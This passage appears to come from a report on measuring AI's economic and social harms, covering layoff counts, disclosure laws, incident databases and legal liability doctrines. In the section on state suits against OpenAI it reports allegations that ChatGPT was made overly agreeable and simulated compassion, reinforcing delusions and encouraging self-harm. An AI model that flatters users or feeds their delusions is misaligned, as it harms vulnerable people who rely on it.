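Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce. CME Group (2026) says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger's staff also follow company statements and news coverage. They assign each cut to one reason, such as a closing, a lost contract or economic conditions, and they added AI to the list of reasons in 2023.

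Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes two cases that show how the firm's staff decide whether to attribute job cuts to AI. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger attributed those cuts to AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put the 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers that give new technology as the main reason without clearly tying the cuts to AI. Both decisions depended on what the employer had said, and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that Challenger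 counts the reasons employers give without verifying them.

The 2025 totals come from the *Challenger Report* (2026), which Challenger, Gray & Christmas published that January. The October and November 2026 totals come from Human Resources Director, a trade publication.

| Period | Announced job cuts | Cuts citing AI | Share citing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
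| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| July 2026 | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose almost fivefold between 2025 and 2026, but the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI rose only 2.6-fold. The share rose faster because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons in 2026. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts from DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting programme.

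Some of the increase may also reflect a change in what employers say. Challenger put 20,219 job cuts in the "possibly AI" category in 2025, but only 12, all at Montefiore, in the first seven months of 2026. If all 20,219 were counted as AI cuts, the 2025 total would be about 75,000 and the increase since then would be 1.9-fold. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says companies have gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it".

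The monthly figures vary so widely partly because a few large companies can dominate them. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI among the reasons. Challenger records the full announced figure even when the cuts will take years. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) for November puts announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, at 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those are Procter & Gamble's and Challenger coded them as AI, one company's plan for 2030 accounts for most of the month's AI total.

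Challenger assigns each job cut a single reason, so the shares add up to 100% even when the cuts required two causes together. For example, if an insurer would have kept its staff with either higher profits or less capable software, Challenger counts the cuts under whichever reason the insurer stressed.

### Why companies overstate or understate AI's part

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway. A chief executive who admits to weak sales or overhiring looks worse than one who claims to be modernising. The management scholar Peter Cappelli told CFO Brew that AI layoffs are "the kind of thing investors want to hear". In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, says the labour data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

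Some layoff announcements that cite AI are accurate but easy to misread. Another of CFO Brew's interviewees says that many companies are moving money, for example by cutting staff on one product to pay for AI work on another. Those people might have kept their jobs without AI, so AI is a counterfactual cause of the layoffs. But no software has taken over their work, so an economist who looked for the effect in occupations with high AI exposure scores could miss it.

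Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Andy Challenger says that naming AI can drive away current and prospective employees. Montefiore's new union contract requires the hospital to meet union leaders if it is replacing workers with AI, which gave it a reason not to admit any such replacement. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that companies have little incentive to report harms when doing so exposes them to lawsuits or bad publicity.

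The Challenger series has errors in both directions, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on AI's effect. Visokay and colleagues could correct for their AI-text detector's errors because they had tested it on pages of known origin, but nobody has a comparable set of layoffs with known causes to use in correcting the Challenger series.

The series also leaves out hiring that never happens, which was the source of the payroll gap among young workers. An employer that stops recruiting trainees has no layoff to announce. The series is narrow even as a count of lost jobs, because the US government's survey of employers normally records well over a million layoffs and dismissals a month. The Challenger figures are best read as a record of how employers publicly explain large cuts.

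### New York's checkbox

New York State asks employers about automation in a legal filing. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act normally requires 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. The law covers layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees, and of 25 or more if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). In March 2025 the state added a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

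More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box linking the layoffs to AI or automation. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among them, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. After Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that October, he said they were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Amazon's unticked box is consistent with his later statement and does not contradict the earlier one, which was a forecast.

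Challenger placed 109,030 of the job cuts announced in 2025 in New York. If employers there had cited AI as often as employers nationally, they would have attributed roughly 5,000 of those cuts to it, which makes the zero in the state's filings surprising. The number could be lower because technology companies make many of their cuts in other states and small layoffs require no notice. But New York asks employers only whether automation contributed to a layoff, while Challenger records the main reason, so New York's filings should include more cases.

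The form's design probably explains part of the difference. An empty box can mean that automation played no part, that the employer never considered the matter, or that its lawyers saw no benefit in ticking it. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), says employers still need clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

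Other states are writing similar rules. California's SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves size thresholds and penalties unchanged. SB 951 takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish quarterly totals. Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, also covers AI's part in layoffs that require a notice.

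Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. Employers, including federal agencies, would have to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to Giella. Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, says the data would also cover hiring and retraining. Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Andy Challenger expects regulation to make companies more careful about what they announce. If he is right, the public statements his firm counts could become less informative just as the official figures begin.

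### Asking firms that have not cut anyone

Surveys can reach employers that have announced no layoffs, including those that have stopped hiring. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce their firms' employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees, asked separately, expected a small increase.

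Executives answering an anonymous survey have less reason to please investors than executives announcing a layoff, so the survey answers are probably more candid, though not necessarily more accurate. An executive who reports "no effect" is comparing the firm with how they imagine it would be without the software. If a firm with 150 employees hired one fewer graduate because of a chatbot, AI has reduced its employment by 0.7%, but the person filling in the survey might not notice.

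Total employment can also stay the same while the kinds of workers hired change. CFO Brew cites a study in which chief financial officers expected a shift from routine clerical work towards skilled technical roles. A firm that replaced ten clerks with ten engineers could truthfully report no effect on total employment, even though ten clerks had lost their jobs.

### How a harm gets into an incident database

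Several organisations collect accounts of all kinds of harm from AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case by linking to a published account, usually a news article. Editors decide whether the account describes a harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part, and they group all accounts of the same event under one incident number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and group news articles for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database.

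*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the MIT tracker contained 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The largest group, with 567, involved malicious actors such as fraudsters, and 196 involved misinformation. Only 24, or 1.6%, were in the category for socioeconomic and environmental harms, which includes most of the harms to jobs and resources that people blame on AI.

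That 1.6% is not evidence that such harms are rare. Each entry lists a year, a source, an alleged developer, an alleged deployer and the people allegedly harmed. If 1,000 accounting firms each hired one fewer trainee because of AI, no newspaper would report the vacancies that were never advertised, and the people who would have filled them wouldn't know they had missed out. If a journalist wrote about the overall decline and a database editor accepted the article, the 1,000 lost jobs would count as one entry, the same as one wrongful arrest.

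The MIT tracker also rates the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm and harm to democracy. Employment is not one of the ten, so a lost job would have to go under financial harm. The ratings are ranks, like "minor" and "severe", so nobody can add them up to tell whether ten minor harms are worse than one severe harm.

The number of recorded incidents may rise because journalists are covering AI more, so a rise does not show that AI is doing more harm. The disaster database used in the heatwave studies has a similar bias. Users could fill some of the gaps by reporting what happened to them, but Abercrombie and colleagues find that people often don't report harms, largely because they know so little about what AI systems do.

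Incident databases are more useful for general causation, because one well-documented case can establish that a kind of harm is possible and how it happens. The entries also list a developer and a deployer, which the payroll studies and the counts of AI-written text do not.

### What rules like those for death certificates would require

Officials already record the causes of each death individually. In most countries a doctor or coroner fills in a certificate that sets out the chain of events. If a woman breaks her hip in a fall and dies of a blood clot in her lung, the doctor writes the clot on the first line, the fracture below it and the fall below that. Conditions that contributed but weren't part of the chain, such as diabetes, go in a separate section. Coders then apply the World Health Organization's rules to select the underlying cause, the disease, injury or accident that started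 the chain, which in this case is the fall. The rules also cover how to handle a sequence that makes no medical sense.

Applying the same rule to layoffs would give some odd results. Suppose an insurer loses money, buys AI claims software to cut costs and dismisses 50 claims handlers. The underlying cause would be the financial loss, because it started the chain, and AI would be only an intermediate step. If statisticians instead recorded what now does the handlers' work, the cause would be AI. They could defend either rule, but they would have to apply the same one to every employer. They would also have to record the other causes, so that researchers could count every layoff in which AI played any part.

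They would also need a definition of AI that settled cases like Montefiore's, and evidence beyond the employer's word. Useful records would include the date the software came into use, the tasks the dismissed staff did, and the amount of work before and after that date. If the number of claims the insurer received fell by half over the same months, the software probably replaced few people.

A doctor usually has no stake in what killed a patient, whereas an employer has several in how it explains a layoff. Inspectors could deal with this by auditing a random sample of layoffs, which would supply the known cases that the Challenger series lacks. Suppose the audits showed that employers cite AI for 80% of the layoffs it causes and for 10% of those it doesn't. November's 28% would then imply a true share of:

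(28 − 10) / (80 − 10) ≈ 26%

If employers admitted to only 40% of the layoffs that AI caused, the true share would be (28 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 60%. The published figure is the same in both cases, so readers can infer little from it about AI's true share until somebody measures how honest employers are.

Even death certificates are limited as evidence of what caused a death. Many US states ask doctors whether tobacco contributed to a death and let them answer "probably" or "unknown". Health agencies still estimate deaths from smoking mainly with attributable fractions, because a doctor can't tell whether a particular smoker would have had the heart attack anyway. A manager may be just as unsure whether a job would have been cut without AI.

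Jobs that employers never fill would need a different kind of record. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). An employer that hired 12 trainees last year and six this year, for example, would have to estimate how many it would have hired without AI. Its estimate may be no more reliable than those of economists, who have struggled to answer the same question with the payroll records of millions of workers.

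## How courts connect many defendants to a shared harm

A judge hearing a claim for compensation has to decide for one side or the other, even when the economic evidence is inconclusive. In most civil cases, claimants win by showing that their version of the facts is more likely true than not. Judges were dealing with harms that have many causes long before AI, and some of their rules require a company to pay even when the court hasn't determined exactly how much harm it caused.

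### What a claimant must prove

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award compensation. In negligence, the most common tort, the claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and a recognised injury. Suppose chemicals leak from a tannery into a family's well and make a child ill. The tannery had a duty to take reasonable care not to harm its neighbours, and it breached that duty if it ignored a cracked tank. The leak caused the illness if the child would otherwise have stayed healthy. Illness and property damage are recognised injuries, but many other losses are not.

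Under the usual legal test of causation, called the but-for test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test uses the same counterfactual as a leave-one-out comparison, but the answer is yes or no instead of an amount. The harm must also not be too remote (in US terms, the conduct must be a proximate cause). If the child's mother stayed at home and missed a meeting that would have won her a contract, the leak is a but-for cause of the lost contract, but most courts would consider that loss too remote to make the tannery pay for it.

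### When removing one polluter changes nothing

Suppose ten factories each release one kilogram of a poison into a river, and seven kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If any one factory had released nothing, the other nine would still have killed them. Each factory therefore fails the but-for test, even though together they killed the fish. In the capped electricity auction, too, removing a single company's data centres would probably have left the price unchanged.

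The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test in the 1980s that avoids this result. Under this test, conduct is a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS), meaning that a group of conditions was enough to produce the harm with that conduct but not without it. Any seven of the ten factories released just enough poison to kill the fish, and six would not have been enough. Every factory belongs to a group of seven like this, so all ten are causes.

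The NESS test identifies which factories caused the harm but not how much each should pay. Under joint and several liability, the traditional rule in many places, the fishery's owner could collect the whole loss from one factory, which would then have to pursue the other nine for their shares. Under proportional liability, each factory would pay a tenth of the loss.

Burman (2022), in *A New Causal Pathway for Recovery in Climate Change Litigation?*, proposes combining the NESS test with proportional liability for claims against oil companies. He argues that no claimant will ever show that one company's emissions were necessary for the whole of a flood or heatwave. He thinks better climate science makes this harder to show because it reveals how small each company's contribution is. Better science also weakens the case for relaxing the rules of proof, because courts have mostly relaxed them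 for claimants who could not find out who had harmed them.

The but-for test works for part of a loss if the harm grows with every contribution. Without Chevron's emissions, a heatwave would have been slightly cooler and the damage slightly smaller. Callahan and Mankin estimate that difference. The NESS test matters most for harms with a threshold, such as a flood that overtops a wall, but it can count almost anyone as a cause. If ten million motorists had released the poison instead of ten factories, every motorist would be a cause. Courts therefore usually require a contribution to be substantial, without setting a percentage.

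### Paying by market share

Sometimes a claimant knows that one of several companies harmed them but cannot tell which. From the 1940s to 1971, US doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages, and some of the daughters from those pregnancies developed cancer as young women. About 200 companies had made DES, many using the same formula. By the time Judith Sindell developed a tumour, she could not establish which company had made her mother's pills.

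In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed Judith Sindell to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug DES. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

The *Sindell* rule is crude for one claimant but fairly accurate over many. Suppose 1,000 daughters each lost $1 million, and one company had sold 20% of the pills. It probably supplied about 200 of the mothers and so caused about $200 million of harm. Under the rule, it pays each daughter $200,000, which also totals $200 million.

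Dividing liability by market share works only if every company's product was equally dangerous. If one company's pills had been half as harmful as the others, it would be paying for injuries that its rivals caused. Many courts have refused to apply market shares to asbestos because some asbestos products release far more dangerous fibres than others. New Hampshire's Supreme Court accepted the method in 2015 for MTBE, a petrol additive that had contaminated the state's groundwater. Suppliers' petrol had mixed so thoroughly that nobody could trace the additive to a particular company. A jury put the total cost at about $816 million, and ExxonMobil had to pay $236 million, based on its 29% market share.

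Language models differ from one another much more than DES pills did. GPT-4o was less likely than a later OpenAI model to challenge users' delusions, so two models with equal market shares could cause very different amounts of harm. A person harmed by a chatbot can also usually identify it from the conversation record, and so does not need market-share liability. Market shares would be more useful for harm from AI-written text of unknown origin, but dividing responsibility by tokens sold would still ignore differences in how safe the models are.

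### Public nuisance, from lead paint to opioids

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to use a road or fish in a river. Governments can sue over a public nuisance without proving that each resident was injured. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. These features suit diffuse harms, and since the 1990s US states and cities have tried to extend the law from blocked roads and foul smells to the sale of harmful products.

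The first big test was lead paint, which damages children's brains as it flakes off old walls. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected the state's claim in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. A California appeals court accepted a similar claim in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), because the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. The companies argued that each should be liable only in proportion to its contribution. The court replied that "proportionality is not a causation issue", and that each company was liable if its promotion had been a substantial factor in the harm. The companies later settled for $305 million. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court followed that reasoning in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order,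 and Decree*, 2026).

An Oklahoma opioid case shows how a public nuisance claim can fail. In 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards treating the state's addiction crisis, although the company had sold only about 3% of the opioids prescribed there. The state's Supreme Court overturned the order in 2021. It held that selling a lawful product did not violate a public right, that the company had no control over the drugs once it had sold them, and that it could otherwise remain liable indefinitely. The judges also worried that the same reasoning could make sugar producers liable for obesity.

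A federal judge in Ohio ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties $650 million, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products, including claims that sought only abatement. By contrast, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a judge in West Virginia could order drug distributors to fund abatement under that state's law.

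The evidence that opioids cause addiction is equally strong in all three states. The results differed because state laws are worded differently and judges disagreed about how far to extend an old doctrine. Opioid companies have still agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements, because a company facing thousands of claims in dozens of states can't count on winning them all.

### What the tobacco settlement avoided

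For about 40 years, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost. The companies argued that smokers had chosen to smoke, and that nobody could prove cigarettes had caused a particular person's cancer. From 1994, US states sued to recover what they had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The argument about choice didn't apply to the states, and they could use averages rather than prove what had caused each patient's illness. For example, if smoking accounts for 7% of the $2 billion a state spends on Medicaid each year, the state loses $140 million a year, even if nobody can tell which patients would have fallen ill anyway.

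In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states, having already settled with the other four. They agreed to pay the 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years. The annual payments vary with cigarette sales, and the companies divide them by market share. The settlement also barred the companies from advertising with billboards or cartoon characters and required them to publish millions of pages of internal documents.

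No judge or jury had to decide how many people smoking had killed in each state, or which brands they had smoked. But the companies and states negotiated the total payment, so it does not measure the harm. The companies immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, which passed much of the cost on to smokers, and most states spent little of the money on discouraging smoking.

### Climate claims

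When Burman wrote in January 2022, no court had ordered an emitter to pay damages for a climate-related event. He noted that the first damages claim against a major emitter to reach the evidence stage was brought by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru. Melting glaciers had swollen a lake above the city, and Lliuya feared that a flood would destroy his house. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German electricity company that researchers held responsible for 0.47% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked it to pay about €17,000, the same share of the cost of flood defences.

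In May 2025, the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that German property law can in principle require a large emitter to pay for protection against climate damage in proportion to its share of emissions. Neither the distance between Germany and Peru nor the existence of many other emitters ruled out such a claim. But court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years at only about 1%. The judges considered this too low and dismissed the claim, so they never had to determine how much RWE had added to the danger.

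In the United States, most of the argument has been about whether state courts may hear such claims. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. The Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists nuisance, trespass and breach of Colorado's consumer protection law among their claims. Boulder County's *U.S. Supreme Court decides to hear climate case* (2026) reports that Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed and that the US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review that decision.

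The US Supreme Court heard Boulder's case against the oil companies on 5 October 2026. Some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). But the justices are being asked whether federal law rules out such claims and whether the Court has jurisdiction (Ballotpedia, *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*), not how much of Boulder's losses the companies caused.

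Saad found that claimants in US climate cases had made little use of attribution science by 2023. Many of the cases had not reached the stage of proving damage, and claims that a company deceived consumers do not depend on attribution science. If claimants reach that stage, proportional liability would limit what they can recover. In its 2018 complaint, for example, Rhode Island attributed almost 15% of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1965 and 2015 to 21 companies. If that figure is right, the state could recover at most about 15% of its climate losses from them.

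### The social media trials of 2026

Section 230, a 1996 US law, gives social media companies a defence that oil companies lack, because it protects websites from liability for what their users post. Claimants have therefore sued over the design of the apps. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state's complaint deliberately targeted Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than treating the company as a publisher. The features at issue include endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications, and software that recommends posts and people.

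In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and for failing to warn about the dangers. It awarded $6 million to one claimant, a young woman named Kaley, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June and that both companies have appealed.

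New Mexico had to prove something different because it sued on behalf of its whole population. In the first of the case's two parts, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its apps. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the apps because Meta had not properly informed them, or who would not have used them if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. They did not have to find that any of those people had become ill.

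The judge alone heard the second part, on public nuisance. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, estimated how many teenagers' problems would not have existed without social media. He drew on the medical literature and a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils, and adjusted for the confounders the survey recorded.

| Problem among young people in New Mexico | Share due to social media, by Ward's estimate |
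|---|---|
| At least one mental health concern, ages 11 to 17 | 21% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating, middle school only | 40% |

These attributable fractions are high compared with what most research on social media would support. Like other survey estimates, they could partly reflect unrecorded confounders or unhappy teenagers' greater use of social media. State figures for 2023 show that pupils who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than others to have symptoms of depression. That difference could account for 26% of cases only if every pupil with symptoms was an hourly user, so Ward's figure probably also includes harm from lighter use.

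Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the studies alongside evidence from doctors, teachers and Meta's own researchers. That is a reasonable way to apply a more-likely-than-not standard, but it leaves the scientific dispute unsettled.

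The percentages also cover all social media. In a 2024 survey that New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites, 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Following the lead paint ruling, Biedscheid held that Meta was liable because its apps were a substantial factor, whatever its rivals had done. He gave weight to educators who said Instagram caused them more trouble than other apps. He also wrote that Meta's design made harm highly probable even without the percentages, so the ruling might have been the same without Ward's testimony.

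A state does not have to identify which teenagers make up Ward's 21%, but an individual teenager would have to show that social media probably caused their own condition. Ward's figures alone would not show this, because 21% is far below the half that the doubling-of-risk rule requires.

The ruling was more precise about how the harm occurred. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, because it does not recommend people or posts to teenagers. He declined to order changes to endless scrolling and autoplay, partly because those features affect how content appears, so ordering changes could conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech.

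In August 2026 Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years and refused to include new clinics. He also reduced the sum to reflect Meta's market share, without giving a percentage. Meta said it would appeal.

The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) reports that later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with 48 states. The deal, which still needed court approval, ended a federal trial before a verdict. The states had sought around $200 billion, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). About $5.3 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying the same amount.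 Like the tobacco companies, Meta negotiated the total without a finding on how many children it had harmed.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists alleged results including reinforced delusions, dangerous medical advice and encouragement to self-harm.

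The eight states suing OpenAI base their claims on consumer protection law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the states' strategy to the one that won New Mexico a combined $942 million in a penalty and an abatement fund.

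A deception claim avoids most of the problems of attribution. Suppose a state proves that OpenAI misled 10,000 residents about safety, and the law allows a penalty of $5,000 for each. OpenAI would owe $50 million even if none of them were harmed. The state would have to prove what the company told people and what it knew, which internal emails and test results can show. Because the state wouldn't have to prove harm, a victory would reveal little about how much illness ChatGPT has caused.

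Dozens of private suits are pending against OpenAI, and the individual claimants must prove causation. They have one advantage over claimants in social media cases, because a chat record shows exactly what the model wrote to the person and when. If a chatbot gave someone a wrong dose and they took it, the causal link is direct. Causation is harder to prove when a user was already suicidal, because the family must show that the person would probably have lived without the chatbot's replies.

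All these suits concern either injuries that courts already recognise or false claims about a product. No account of the nine states' cases mentions lost jobs or a decline in public debate.

### Why lost jobs and degraded debate are hard to sue over

A graduate who can't find work and sues the leading AI developers would probably lose, even if economists had proved that AI caused the entire payroll gap among young workers.

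The first problem is the economic-loss rule. Courts generally do not let people recover in negligence for lost income unless it follows from an injury to them or damage to their property. When a gas leak near Los Angeles led thousands of residents to move out, local shops lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the shops could not recover the lost income from the gas company. The judges feared that there would be no sensible place to limit liability, because the shops' suppliers and those suppliers' employees had lost money too. AI's effects on employment would spread even further than the losses from the leak.

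The graduate would also have trouble with breach and remoteness. Selling a product that lets customers manage with fewer staff is ordinary competition, and no general rule of tort law forbids it. An employer made the decision not to hire, had other reasons to consider, and might have used a different model. A claimant in a US federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a judgment could remedy. A lost job is concrete enough, but it is very hard to trace to one developer.

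Discrimination law is a better route because it creates a duty that negligence law does not. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed together with a claim that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them because of their age. They have to show that the software treated a protected group unfairly, but they don't have to show that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. Publishers who have lost clicks to Google's AI summaries face the same economic-loss rule, and at least one, Penske Media, has sued under competition law instead.

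Degraded public debate is harder still to bring to court. It resembles interference with a public right in nuisance law, since Smuha's societal harm is also damage to an interest that everyone shares. But the American Law Institute's widely used summary of tort law describes public rights in terms of health, safety, peace, comfort and convenience, and courts would have to extend that list to include public debate. Social media companies have already opposed applying nuisance law to their products, arguing that nuisance should involve the use of land and that they had not interfered with any public right (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

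An individual voter would probably lack standing, because federal courts do not hear complaints about a harm that everyone suffers in the same general way. The voter would also have to trace the harm to the defendant. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court found that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Similarly, someone who blamed a chatbot for the tone of an election would have to rule out television, politicians and other chatbots as causes.

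Even a claimant with standing would have to overcome the First Amendment, which protects most political speech, including much that is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they require an identifiable victim. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In an early ruling in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat them as speech. If other judges agreed, developers would lose one defence, but claimants would still have to identify a legally recognised injury.

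### Europe's revised product liability rules

European law makes some of this easier to prove, but only for certain kinds of damage. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products newly placed on the market. It replaces rules from 1985, under which it was unclear whether software was a product at all. Software now counts, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. (Free, open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt.)

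A claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their damage. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes both the defect and the causal link easier to prove. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company proves otherwise.

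Suppose a teenager becomes severely depressed after months of using an AI companion app. The family could demand the app's safety tests and chat records. If these were too complex to settle the matter, the family could win by showing that a defect in the app was a likely cause, without explaining how the model produced its replies. The company might respond that the teenager was already ill. It might also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive's introductory notes say is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful advice is a defect in the software or information.

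The directive's presumptions apply only to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Only individuals can claim. According to its introductory notes, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, so an unemployed graduate could not use the directive. National laws may allow claims for other losses, but usually without these presumptions. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make proof easier in fault-based claims against AI developers or users, but withdrew it in 2025.

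For damage on the list, an injured person does not have to work out which company did what. If the developer of a model and the maker of an app are both liable for the same damage, the person can collect the full amount from either one, and the two companies must then divide the cost between themselves.

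## Dividing a harm among developers, deployers and users

When a court holds two companies liable for the same damage, they still have to settle how much each pays. If economists have already established how much of a harm is due to AI, only this split remains.

Three invented firms sell AI-written articles. Firm A supplies 50 units of text, B supplies 30 and C supplies 20. Fact-checkers can deal with 40 units, and every unit beyond that does one unit of harm:

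harm = 100 − 40 = 60

Four rules for dividing the harm give very different answers:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Leave-one-out | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Each firm acting alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
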